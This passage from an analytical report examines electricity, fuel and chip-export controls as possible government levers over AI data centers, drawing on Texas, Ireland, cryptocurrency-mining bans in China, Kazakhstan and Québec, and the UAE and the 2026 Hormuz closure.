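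Companies were apparently willing to tell the state a great deal when their power supply depended on it, but almost nothing otherwise. ERCOT thought some companies were nervous about revealing their exact locations, so it offered to publish only the county. It will not name the projects that decline.

This is the most useful result of the Texas case for AI governance. Texas could presumably have used the same threat to learn the number and type of chips at each site and which AI developers were renting them. A regulator would need some way to check the answers, and companies that planned to stay off the grid would have less reason to reply. But a government unwilling to refuse power to an AI company could still use the connection process to find out who is building what.

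### Ireland's halt on new connections

Data centers used 5% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2015 and 23% in 2025, according to the CSO, the national statistics office. They are heavily concentrated around the capital. They account for roughly half of metered consumption in Dublin and neighbouring Meath, according to Philip Lee's *Re-balancing the digital bargain*.

In November 2021, the CRU told the grid operators to offer data centers connections only when consistent with the needs of the electricity system. Being in a congested area counted against an applicant, so the direction most affected projects around Dublin. The CRU said that a moratorium would be inappropriate, but William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections* says the criteria were so strict that they amounted to one.

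The CSO's figures show what happened to consumption in the years that followed.

| Year | Data center use (GWh) | Growth on previous year | Share of national use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4,012 | 32% | 14% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 31% | 18% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 20% | 21% |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 10% | 22% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 10% | 23% |

Consumption nearly doubled in the four years after the halt. Companies that already had connection agreements kept building and filling their sites, and Philip Lee reports a projection that existing contracts alone would take data centers to 31% of Irish demand by 2034. Growth did slow a lot, perhaps partly because of the halt, but the figures don't isolate its effect from other causes.

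Refusing new connections is therefore a slow way to limit computing if the government has already promised a lot of power. A regulator that wanted results within a year or two would have to break or renegotiate existing agreements, which would be far more contentious.

Ireland's data centers together drew an average of about 875 MW in 2025, less than the 1,020 to 1,275 MW that Colossus 2 alone probably needs at full power. Most of them were built for ordinary cloud services. Even in a country this small, the CSO has no ready-made list of data centers. It finds them by searching for the names of known operators, reading industry reports and looking into customers with high electricity consumption.

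### Does the new Irish rule weaken the grid operator?

In December 2025, the CRU replaced the halt with a policy that lets developers connect again if they provide their own power. Their obligations depend on the size of the connection in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which are roughly equivalent to megawatts.

A site between 1 and 10 MVA must have enough on-site generation to cover its entire grid connection, even after the generation's capacity is discounted for unreliability. For sites above 10 MVA, DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) lists new generation on or near the site that can run on demand, new renewable generation equal to at least 80% of the site's annual use, and the site's location. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, describes the requirement as generation or storage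 that matches the grid capacity the developer wants. Data centre owners will also have to supply electricity to homes and businesses, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025).

The CRU's generation requirement helps the grid, since each new data center comes with a power plant that can help in a cold week. But it also makes it harder to stop a data center by disconnecting it, because a site with generators as large as its grid connection could keep running for as long as it had fuel. The CRU even rewards smaller sites for self-sufficiency. Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision 3* (2026) says that those meeting the generation requirement face no separate mandatory curtailment (orders to cut their demand on the grid when a blackout threatens).

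The grid operators keep some influence. The policy applies to new applications, according to Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025), so it gives data centers that connected earlier no reason to add this kind of generation. A developer with batteries would also be much easier to stop than one with gas turbines, because the batteries would run down within hours.

For a site with turbines, control would move to the gas network, which the CRU also regulates. The CRU has proposed that new industrial customers taking more than 50 MW of gas at peak must accept interruptions. A plant that converts 35% of that energy into electricity would generate about 17 MW, so the limit is low enough to cover most large data centers. But the proposal exempts gas-fired generators that take part in the electricity market, and the December rule pushes data centers into that market.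 If their plants qualify for the exemption, the largest sites could have a secure gas supply as well as their own electricity.

An Irish government that wanted the authority to shut down an AI site would have to write it into the terms of the site's gas supply or generating licence. Nothing suggests that the CRU considered this, and a regulator responsible for a reliable electricity supply had no reason to.

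### What a curtailment order does to a site with generators

When ERCOT tells a data center to use its backup generators or cut its demand, both options have the same effect on the grid, but only using the generators keeps all the chips running.

Data centers already switch to backup power on a large scale. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia caused many of them to switch at almost the same moment, which removed about 1.5 GW of demand from the grid. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar fault in July 2026 removed between 3 and 3.8 GW. Both times, the sites' protective equipment made the switch automatically, without anyone ordering it, and the sudden loss of demand itself endangered the grid.

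How long a site can run on backup generators depends on its fuel supply. A 100 MW data center on diesel generators would burn roughly 650,000 litres a day, assuming 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour. Operators commonly store enough for a day or more. After that, the site would need over 20 tanker deliveries a day, and a gigawatt site would need over 200. Air permits also often limit how many hours backup generators can run, and Senate Bill 6 does not allow operators to exceed those limits.

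Grid emergencies are usually shorter than that. The interruptions in the Duke study averaged about two hours. The worst crisis in ERCOT's history, the winter storm of February 2021, led to about three days of ordered blackouts. A well-supplied site could probably run through most of such an event, and one with no backup would lose less than 1% of its annual operating time. Generators with a gas pipeline could run for months, unless the cold also interrupted the gas supply, as it did in 2021.

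The law may make sites harder to stop over time, because it gives large users good reason to buy more backup generation. McGuireWoods, a law firm, advises that these users will need to consider the increased risk of curtailment when they plan their backup generation.

Curtailment also tends to spare the work that an AI regulator would care about most. *Grid Integration of Gigawatt-Scale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage* (Lu and Xu, 2026) simulates a gigawatt-scale data center under a scheme like the one PJM announced in January 2026, which lets large users connect early if they accept power cuts when the grid is under stress. Every fifteen minutes, the data center requests an amount of power and the operator grants all or part of it. The operator sees only the request and the size of the connection, not what the chips are doing.

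Lu and Xu assume that delays to the training of leading models are very costly, so their software interrupts smaller jobs first and uses batteries to cover some of the shortfall. In their simulation on a standard test network, the data center completes 98.1% of its most important training despite the cuts. A much deeper cut would eventually reach the main training run, but a company facing a power limit will choose what to switch off, and that will usually be its least valuable work.

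To stop a training run, a government would need to order a company to stop computing, whatever the source of its electricity. That would be a different legal power from curtailment, and officials would need access to the site to check that the company complied.

### Bans on new data centers elsewhere

*From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) lists the grid operators of Alberta, Denmark and the Netherlands as also having paused new applications for connections. In January 2026, the Dutch began ranking applicants by their importance to society, with housing, hospitals, schools and national defence near the front. A country might do this to keep data centers from delaying housing. Marciniak cites a warning to some housing developers in West London that they might wait until 2037 for electricity, partly because data centers had taken up the capacity.

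The Dutch ranking is unusual because it depends on what the applicant will use the power for. Most connection rules depend only on how much power the applicant wants, where, and whether they can pay. Officials who can put a hospital ahead of a data center could in principle put one AI company ahead of another, though they would need some way to compare them.

Local authorities in the United States can also refuse to supply water. Song and colleagues mention a utility authority near Detroit that suspended water supply to one data center for twelve months. That is closer to a chokepoint than anything in Abbott's order, which treated every developer in the queue alike. It may not be a strong one, since a developer can often switch to a cooling system that uses little water. In Chile, a court partly annulled the approval of a Google data center in February 2024 and required a new assessment of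 its effect on the local aquifer. Google withdrew the design and said it would propose one with air cooling.

Developers also sue local governments that refuse their projects. In September 2025, Saline Township in Michigan refused to rezone farmland for a campus intended for Oracle and OpenAI. The developer sued, and within weeks the township settled and let the project proceed. A small local government may be unable to use its right to refuse if it can't afford a long court case against a developer with billions of dollars at stake.

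Almost all of these measures are about utility bills, water, noise, housing or blackouts. Abbott's order covered cryptocurrency miners and ordinary cloud companies along with AI developers. The main exception is a national moratorium on new AI data centers, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026. It would last until Congress passes safeguards for AI itself and protections for workers and the environment. The proposal has little chance of passing under an administration that wants to build as many data centers as possible.

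The reason for a restriction affects what will satisfy the government. A company can answer a complaint about bills by paying for its own transmission lines, and a complaint about reliability by building a power plant, but neither makes its AI safer. Campaigners who support local bans out of worry about AI may lose allies once the developer offers cheaper electricity or quieter cooling. Even so, concern about bills and water has produced a freeze in the country's fastest-growing data center market, which concern about AI has never come close to doing.

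### Where the refused projects went

A refused project is hard to track because its developer may already have applied elsewhere. Senate Bill 6 requires companies to disclose duplicate requests within Texas, but not those in Oklahoma or Ohio.

Figures that Song and colleagues collected for different markets at least show where companies are planning to build.

| Market | Operating (MW) | Planned (MW) | Planned divided by operating |
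|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 850 | 250 | 0.3 |
| Dublin | 1,260 | 695 | 0.6 |
| London | 1,290 | 1,300 | 1.0 |
| Frankfurt | 800 | 1,228 | 1.5 |
| Virginia | 11,300 | 37,500 | 3.3 |
| Dallas | 1,800 | 10,000 | 5.6 |

Planned capacity is low in Amsterdam and Dublin, where authorities halted connections, and very high in Virginia and Dallas. The table doesn't prove that any particular project left Dublin for Virginia, and many of the planned American sites will never open. But companies evidently found other places to propose data centers easily while Amsterdam and Dublin turned them away.

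In Texas, most of the refused projects seem to have waited. The pause was temporary, and leaving was expensive. Under draft rules, a developer that withdrew a project of 75 MW or more would get back only 20% of its remaining deposit. Others could go off-grid. Kern argues that the Texas projects under construction tend to have their own power and a customer, and gives the example of an off-grid plant that Chevron is building to supply Microsoft.

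A governor can delay hundreds of projects within a day, but a developer needs only one other jurisdiction to accept its project. Texas is large enough that a long freeze there would slow the whole American industry for a while, particularly if Virginia imposed one too. Even Ireland's regulator, whose authority covers the whole country, can't stop companies from building abroad.

FERC's orders to the regional operators are the closest thing to a national lever. If FERC set the terms on which large users connect, the same conditions, including what a site must disclose, could apply across most of the country. Extending them to the main Texas grid would require a change in the law. They also would not cover data centers that never connect to a grid, and every restriction that applies only to the grid gives developers another reason to build off-grid.

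## Cryptocurrency mining: governments that cut off power to computing

Some governments have tried to drive out cryptocurrency mining by cutting off its electricity. This is the closest precedent for an energy control on AI, because miners also run specialised chips in large halls that use a lot of power. Bitcoin miners compete to guess a number, and the winner adds the next batch of transactions to a shared record called the blockchain and receives newly issued bitcoins. Every guess is equally likely to win, so a miner's profit depends mostly on how many guesses its machines make per second and how little it pays for power.

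China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, Kazakhstan cut off miners' electricity in 2022, and the Canadian province of Québec has treated miners as a separate class of electricity customer since 2019. None of these governments tried to control the chips miners use.

### China's ban

In May 2021, the Chinese government's Financial Stability and Development Committee called for a crackdown on mining. The provinces carried it out, largely through electricity companies. On 18 June, officials in Sichuan gave power companies two days to stop supplying 26 suspected mines and told them to look for others among their customers. Inner Mongolia opened a telephone hotline for reporting mines.

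The Bitcoin network's total computing power, known as its hash rate, fell immediately after the largest mining country banned mining. Anyone can estimate the hash rate from how quickly miners find winning numbers. It fell to 57 exahashes per second (57 billion billion guesses) on 27 June, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). About six months later, on 21 December, it was at 194, almost back to its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248.

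The table shows the centre's estimates of where the mining took place. The first two columns come from *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021).

| Share of world Bitcoin mining | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
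| Russia | – | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% |
| Iran | – | 4.6% | 3.1% | 0.1% |

The United States gained the most mining after China's ban, particularly in Georgia, Texas and Kentucky, which had cheap power and laws that favored miners. But China's share had already dropped by almost 30 percentage points before the ban, so the ban sped up a move already under way. The figures don't distinguish machines that left China from new ones that miners bought elsewhere.

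Bitcoin's rules helped the total recover. The software issues the same number of new bitcoins however many miners take part, and it makes the guessing easier when some drop out, so every machine that kept running after the ban earned more. This gave miners abroad a reason to expand, and those who had lost their electricity a reason to plug in again as soon as they could.

### Miners who hid

Most miners join a pool, which combines their guesses and shares the winnings. The pools can see roughly where each miner connects from. Cambridge's 2021 figures use data from four pools with about 37% of the network's hash rate. When the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (2020) launched its map, it explained that it extrapolates from such a sample to the world.

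The method fails when miners hide their location by connecting through a virtual private network or another proxy, because they then appear to be wherever the proxy is. It put 3.1% of world mining in Germany and 2.0% in Ireland in January 2022, although the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance knows of no significant mining in either country. Electricity figures are a useful check on such estimates. If mining machines used 50 joules per trillion guesses, Ireland's supposed share would have needed about 185 MW, which is nearly a third of what all Irish data centers drew that year and too much to go unnoticed.

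The same problem may explain an odd jump in China's share, from zero in July and August 2021 to 22.3% in September. Miners could hardly have built that many hidden sites in a month. Cambridge thinks it more likely that many never stopped, but used foreign proxies until the danger seemed to have passed, then switched to Chinese ones because a slow connection reduces a miner's earnings. If so, China's true share never reached zero, and the August figures for other countries are too high.

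The January figures are probably better, and they put China's remaining hash rate at about 40 exahashes per second. Before the ban it was between 70 and 90, if the network's total that April was between 150 and 190. The ban therefore seems to have cut Chinese mining by about half. The American hash rate rose by 45 exahashes per second between June and January, roughly enough to replace what China lost.

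The mining that remained in China would have used about 2 GW, assuming 50 joules per trillion guesses. That is more than Colossus 2 needs. The mining was illegal and the government owns the main grid companies, but miners kept going by scattering small operations and using electricity that never passed through the grid. Some local officials may also have knowingly ignored them. The estimate is rough, but even half that much hidden power use would be a poor result for a government with so much control over electricity.

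The ban may also have defeated its environmental purpose. Cambridge cites research suggesting that the ban made Bitcoin's environmental footprint worse, because miners who left China could no longer use its hydropower.

### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan has a long border with China and had cheap electricity in 2021. Its mining peaked that October at 27 exahashes per second. At the same assumed efficiency, this required about 1.4 GW, roughly a tenth of the country's average demand. Nobody had built power plants for it, and repeated power failures followed towards the end of the year.

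In January 2022, a week-long internet shutdown during mass protests forced cryptocurrency miners in Kazakhstan to stop work. On 24 January, the national grid operator, KEGOC, cut off electricity to miners, including registered ones, to relieve a power shortage. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, the government also raised taxes on mining and began to crack down on unregistered operations.

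Kazakhstan's share of world mining fell from 18% in August to 13% in January, but this overstates the decline because mining was growing faster elsewhere. Kazakhstan's hash rate in January was only 9% below its peak and still higher than in August. The January average also mostly covers the period before KEGOC's cut, so it provides little evidence of how well the cut worked.

Kazakhstan's experience is a warning to countries that take in computing operations that another government has expelled. Miners could arrive within weeks, long before anyone could build a power station. A large AI campus takes a year or more to build, so its host would have more time to plan or to refuse.

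### Québec's tariff for one kind of computing

China and Kazakhstan treated mining as an emergency. Québec made rules for it, and these come closer to what an AI regulator might want.

Hydro-Québec, Quebec's state-owned utility, had welcomed miners when it had power to spare. By 2018 it had received requests for more than 18,000 MW, according to Mondaq. That was well over a third of all the power available to the province. Many of those projects would probably never have opened, but a spokesman told The Narwhal that miners would soon have used up Hydro-Québec's spare capacity and raised everyone's rates.

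In April 2019, Quebec's energy regulator, the Régie de l'énergie, created a separate class of customer for "cryptographic use applied to blockchains" and reserved 300 MW for it. The resulting Rate CB applies to any site with at least 50 kilowatts of installed capacity for mining. That threshold is very low. Five H100 servers would draw about that much, and the threshold in Texas's Senate Bill 6 is 1,500 times higher.

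Miners on this tariff have to accept interruptions. Hydro-Québec's *Modifications proposées au tarif pour usage cryptographique appliqué aux chaînes de blocs* (2026) sets out the current terms and the utility's proposed changes. On two hours' notice, Hydro-Québec can order a customer to cut its demand to 5% of its peak over the past twelve months, for up to 300 hours a year. A large miner normally pays 4.3 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour, plus a charge for its peak demand. Power it uses without authorisation costs 18.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and power above the 5% limit during an interruption costs one dollar. A 10 MW mine that ignored an order would owe an extra $9,500 an hour.

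Hydro-Québec's *Conditions related to cryptographic use applied to blockchains* also covers customers who lie. The utility can refuse a connection request that contains incorrect information, and customers need its permission to use the electricity for a different purpose. If a customer requests a connection for another purpose and Hydro-Québec finds it mining within five years of the power coming on, the customer must pay the full cost of the connection work. Honest miners pay that cost too, so this clause mainly removes the reward for lying, and the actual penalty is the higher price for unauthorised power.

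New mines also need the provincial government's approval, even at 50 kilowatts, according to Hydro-Québec's *Rate CB*. Hydro-Québec stopped allocating the rest of the 300 MW in January 2023. Miners now use about 115 MW, and Hydro-Québec expects no growth before 2035, according to *A new rate for data centres and a rate adjustment for blockchains* (2026). Québec has contained mining without banning it, but it did nothing to stop miners from moving elsewhere.

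Québec has been less successful at changing the terms afterwards. In 2020, Hydro-Québec selected a mining project in the town of Matane, then put it on hold in late 2023. The Régie de l'énergie, the province's energy regulator, ordered the utility to sign the connection agreement, and it eventually did. Droit-inc's *Jusqu'où Québec peut-il guider la Régie de l'énergie?* (2026) covers the case in its account of a larger dispute over prices. In January 2026, the provincial government issued two decrees, one indicating a minimum price for miners and the other indicating how to calculate a new price for data centers. A judge struck down both in October. She accepted that limiting energy-intensive industries was a legitimate aim, but found that the government had dictated decisions that belonged to the Régie.

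Hydro-Québec is still asking for the increases. According to its *Nouveau tarif CD applicable aux centres de données* (2026), it wants to charge miners 19.5 cents per kilowatt-hour and data centers of 5 MW or more about 13 cents, which would eventually raise an existing data center's bill by 91%. The Régie de l'énergie's *Liste des pièces du projet R-4333-2026* (2026) lists further hearings in December.

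The proposed tariff treats all large data centers alike, whether or not they train AI models. Hydro-Québec reports that British Columbia, by contrast, is reserving 300 MW for data centers that specialise in AI and 100 MW for other data centers from 2026, and will auction both while excluding cryptocurrency miners. So a government can make access to power depend on the kind of computing, at least on paper.

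### Why AI would be harder to move

Chinese miners were used to moving, because they took their machines from Xinjiang to Sichuan and back every year. Rauchs finds that during the 2020 rainy season, when hydropower was cheap, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15% to 61%, while Xinjiang's fell from 55% to under 10%.

An AI company could not move as easily as a cryptocurrency miner. Each mining machine works alone and needs only a power socket, some cooling and an ordinary internet connection. The chips in a large training run exchange data constantly over a fast network inside the building, and many of them need liquid cooling. Mining equipment is also less expensive, at about $1.7 billion per gigawatt, assuming a machine that draws 3 kilowatts costs $5,000. OpenAI's Abilene campus costs at least $33 billion per gigawatt, including the buildings, which the company would have to leave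 behind if it moved.

A company training a leading AI model would also find it harder to hide than a cryptocurrency miner does. A miner can spread 2 GW over thousands of sheds and lose almost no output, because each guess is independent of the others. Training a leading model that way would be far slower, if it worked at all. A company can link a few dozen large sites with dedicated fibre, but inspectors have a much better chance of finding those.

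These differences make energy controls more promising for AI than they were for mining. If a government cut off power to a large AI campus, the same machines would probably not be running in another country a few months later.

An AI company, however, can copy its model to a data center abroad instead of moving its machines. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer in less than half an hour. The company could then carry on if it found enough free chips there. Spare chips are scarce in the numbers that the largest training runs need, so those runs would be significantly delayed, but a company that only wanted to keep serving its customers might be able to resume within days.

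### Why AI would be harder to cut off

A mine that shuts down for two hours loses little more than the income it would have earned, because it has no unfinished work to lose and no customers waiting. An AI company can save a training run and resume it, but its chips lose value while they sit idle and its customers may go to a competitor. The threat of a power cut should therefore worry an AI company more. It also gives the company a much stronger reason to buy generators, and Québec's 5% limit would apply only to power from the grid.

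At a site without generators, the 5% limit would be far more effective than a mild cut. It would leave enough power for storage and some cooling but almost none for the chips, so the company could not protect its most important training run by switching off lesser jobs. But Hydro-Québec can use the clause for only 300 hours a year, or 3.4% of the time, which is enough to get through cold evenings but too little to keep a project from finishing.

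High electricity prices deter AI companies less than they deter miners. The Régie chose 15 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2019 because it expected that price to deter miners, so Hydro-Québec's penalty of a dollar per kilowatt-hour (about 70 US cents) should stop nearly all of them. But an H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws between 1.5 and 1.9 kilowatts, so if it rents for US$2 an hour, it earns more than US$1 per kilowatt-hour. An AI company could therefore ignore the order, pay the penalty and still make money. To shut the chips off, a utility would have to disconnect the site.

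Violations would also be harder to identify with AI. A mining chip can only mine, so an inspector who finds a hall full of them knows what it is used for. The same GPUs, however, can train a dangerous model, run a chatbot or forecast the weather. Québec's treatment of customers who misdeclare their use works only if the utility can tell uses apart, which for AI would require access to the company's records or software as well as its meter.

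Governments were also willing to lose mining because it created few jobs and, in China's view, threatened financial stability. The Logic points out that many of Québec's arguments against mining apply almost equally to AI data centers, which employ few people once built. Yet Québec has largely shut out miners while accepting AI companies at a higher price. A government that regards AI as a source of wealth or military power will be reluctant to cut off its electricity, however easy that would be technically.

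Access to chips may matter more than a national power cut. Mining machines stayed on sale throughout China's ban, and miners could ship the ones they already owned to Texas or Kazakhstan, which is why the ban moved so much mining abroad. If nobody had been able to take machines to the United States or buy new ones there, the American hash rate could not have grown by 45 exahashes per second, and the world total in January 2022 would have been about a quarter lower. An AI company that lost its power would find it harder to get hardware than the miners did, because advanced chips are expensive and the United States restricts where companies can send them. But if the company could get chips in a country with spare electricity, cutting its power at home would mostly move its work there.

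## The Persian Gulf: fuel supply, cheap energy and licensed chips

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is an obvious destination for AI work that has lost its electricity supply elsewhere, because it has gas, desert land and some of the world's largest state investment funds. But it doesn't make advanced chips, so it needs American permission to import them. In 2026, the United States and Israel's war with neighbouring Iran stopped most fuel shipments from the Persian Gulf, an unplanned test of how a fuel blockade affects AI.

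### American chips for Abu Dhabi

In May 2025, the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with 1 GW (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). The Emirati company G42 leads the project. When it received permission to import chips, G42 (2025) said that the campus's first large cluster, Stargate UAE, was for OpenAI. A preliminary agreement in 2025 would have let the UAE import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026).

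The actual approvals came in stages. The table draws on The Nightly's *Nvidia stock climbs as US approves chip sale to the UAE*, The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025), Pietsch's *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (2025), and the July 2026 rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026).

| Date | What Washington allowed | Conditions |
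|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Microsoft could ship chips equal to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s | Stricter technology safeguards |
| By October 2025 | Nvidia exports worth several billion dollars | Came after the UAE planned matching investment in the United States |
| November 2025 | G42 could buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips | Security and reporting requirements |
| July 2026 | Emirati government agencies, G42, its cloud company Core42 and eight American companies could import chips without a licence | For G42 and Core42, the exemption expires on 6 April 2027 |

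The July rule still requires a licence for everyone else in the UAE. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, warn exporters that both the company receiving the chips and every end user must be on the approved list. G42 and Core42 can keep their approved status beyond April if they become American companies or if BIS, the US export control agency, approves them again. In EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), export control experts said they had never seen such a condition and didn't know how a company could meet it.

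The Emirati ambassador in Washington announced on 8 May 2026 that the first batch of chips had arrived, but didn't say how many. He said the campus's first 200 MW would start up "very soon", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026).

Chip supply is likely to limit this campus before power does. If each Blackwell chip needs 1.7 kilowatts of IT power, and cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50%, G42's 35,000 chips would use 70 to 90 megawatts. Filling the first gigawatt would take between 390,000 and 490,000 chips, and filling the whole campus would take at least 2 million.

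Emirati companies are also building in the United States, where they can use American chips without exporting them. Core42 is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 MW, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). Aleria, also from Abu Dhabi, plans to install up to 16,000 Nvidia chips in the United States, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's Aleria to deploy sovereign AI* (2026). If energy were scarcer than chips, one would expect more of this computing to stay in the Emirates.

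### What each side could withhold

The US government could let G42's exemption expire in April. G42 would keep its existing chips but would need a licence for more, and it would struggle to find a substitute. EnterpriseAM notes that no rival chip matches Nvidia's Blackwell for training and that AMD's and Qualcomm's chips need the same US approval. Huawei doesn't have enough chips to meet demand in China, let alone to export.

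The UAE could cut off power to American companies' data centers on its territory, but the companies could build elsewhere. The Gulf's energy may not be especially cheap. Amelia Michael of GovAI, a research organisation, finds that it costs more in the UAE than in the United States. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) cites her work and suggests that companies plan data centers there partly to win over Gulf investors. The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and withholding that money would be more effective than cutting off electricity.

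The UAE could also offer military help. It carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran and kept oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. After the war began, Emirati officials lobbied the White House for better access to chips and got it. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that chips might reach China and that the Emirati royal behind G42 had bought 49% of a Trump family cryptocurrency company. The White House has denied any conflict of interest.

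The chip controls gave Washington real power over the UAE, which it used to obtain investment and an ally in a war. That is legitimate, but it should worry anyone who expects the same controls to keep AI safe, because a government can relax them whenever it wants something else more. In November 2026, Washington approved 300,000 chips for Qatar, up to 200,000 of them for American-owned data centers there, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). A few years earlier, it had blocked large sales to the Gulf for fear that the chips would end up in China.

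### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, to most ships. About a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG), gas chilled so that tankers can carry it, normally passes through the strait.

Middle East Eye reported that Iran let through some ships from China, Russia, India and Pakistan but kept out ships with Western connections. For a few months, Iran could therefore refuse fuel to some customers and let it reach others, which the holder of a chokepoint must be able to do. But it could choose only between ships and countries, and couldn't decide which factories or data centers went without power once a country ran short.

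In April, during a shaky ceasefire, Epoch AI published its analysis of what would happen to AI if the strait stayed closed for many more months. Epoch rated the risks as follows.

| Part of the AI supply chain | How the war could disrupt it | Risk of disruption | Importance to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories in Asia | Shortages of energy and helium | Low | Critically high |
| Data centers in the United States | Energy costs | Low | High |
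| Data centers in Europe and the rest of Asia | Energy costs | Medium | Medium |
| Data centers in the Gulf | Attacks and political risk | Medium to high | Medium |
| Investment from the Gulf | Lost oil and gas revenue, greater caution | High | Medium to high |

The low rating for chip factories depends on chipmakers being profitable enough to absorb higher prices for energy and helium. TSMC used 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, which cost about $3 billion, or roughly 3% of its revenue. Even if the price rose tenfold, the bill would be about 30% of revenue, and TSMC's operating margin is above 50%. By comparison, gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70%. About a third of the world's helium, which chipmakers use to cool silicon wafers, comes from the Gulf, but chipmakers could outbid most other buyers.

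Epoch AI was more worried about planned data centers than existing ones. An existing site would keep running through almost any increase in energy prices, because its owner has already paid for the chips. But if a planned site's total costs rose by 10 to 20%, a weaker cloud company might cancel it. Gulf investment also mattered, but at tens of billions of dollars a year it was a small part of total AI investment, which Epoch AI thought might soon exceed $1 trillion a year. It concluded that a prolonged crisis might slow data center construction but probably wouldn't derail it.

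### How the forecast has held up

The crisis did turn out to be long. Iran reopened the strait in June and declared it closed again within days, according to MarineLink's *Qatari LNG Carriers Re-Enter Hormuz as Traffic Through Strait Slumps* (2026). In July, it attacked more commercial ships. LNG shipments began to recover in September, and 31 loaded tankers left the Gulf in October, the most in any month since the war began. By then the UAE's LNG traffic had returned to its pre-war level, but Qatar's was only a little over 30% of its own, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Hormuz LNG traffic hits highest in October since Iran war began*.

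Some people had expected this to be disastrous for AI. Female Invest's *How the Iran war could derail the AI boom* quotes Marko Papic, a strategist at BCA Research, who predicted that chip production would be severely hit unless the strait was working again within a month. The strait was still mostly closed at his mid-April deadline, but Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, reported no electricity shortages in the first two months of the war. Taiwan's energy supply was still stable in late July, according to *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk* (Chuang, 2026). Epoch AI's forecast has so far looked much more accurate.

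The Gulf's data centers were affected more directly. In March, strikes damaged two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE, and in September the company said it couldn't restore data that customers had kept in only one of its zones there. Epoch AI notes that these weren't AI data centers. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a target and showed it on a map beside an air base that American forces use.

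Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, relays a Reuters report that the UAE now plans to build smaller sites around the country instead of the single 26-square-kilometre campus. Some might be underground, with air defences around them. Reuters relied on unnamed sources and couldn't establish whether the government had approved the new plan.

If the UAE goes ahead, its data centers will be better protected against missiles but harder to see. Satellites can easily find a huge desert campus but would have more trouble finding a dozen sites inside mountains. The US government would still know a good deal about the sites, because it decides who may receive the chips.

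Gulf companies have kept building data centres. In September, Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reported that Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, was going ahead with plans for more than 6 GW.

### Why a fuel shock mostly misses AI

The countries with the most AI computing were also the least exposed. The United States produces more gas than it uses, but its export terminals were already running at capacity. Foreign buyers therefore couldn't outbid American power plants for more gas, and the domestic price stayed stable. xAI's turbines in Southaven burn gas from the same domestic market. China gets only about 3% of its electricity from gas, and Iran was letting some Chinese ships through.

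In countries that do depend on imported gas, AI companies can usually outbid other buyers. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies estimated that a year-long closure could push European gas prices to $40 per million British thermal units, almost four times the prewar level. At that price, a power plant that is 50% efficient would spend about 27 US cents on fuel for each kilowatt-hour. An H100, with its share of the server and cooling, would use 41 to 51 cents' worth of fuel an hour, and it rents for about $2 an hour. Many households and ordinary factories would cut back at much lower gas prices.

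A blockade is therefore a poor way to target AI. It raises the price of heating and food, and the importing country's government decides who loses power first and might well protect its data centers. Cutting off the gas pipeline to a particular site would be far more precise, but normally only the authorities where the pipeline runs can do that.

### Taiwan's gas and the supply of chips

A fuel blockade could do much more damage to AI by stopping chip production. Imported gas generated over 47% of Taiwan's electricity in 2025, according to government figures in EFE's *Taiwán asegura que su suministro de gas natural está "garantizado" hasta septiembre* (2026). Epoch AI put the share at 30 to 40%, so it may have somewhat underestimated the risk. A third of Taiwan's LNG came from Qatar and another third from Australia. The Atlantic Council's *The Iran war tests Taiwan’s energy resilience* says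 Taiwan keeps 11 days of gas in reserve and TSMC alone uses almost 10% of the island's electricity.

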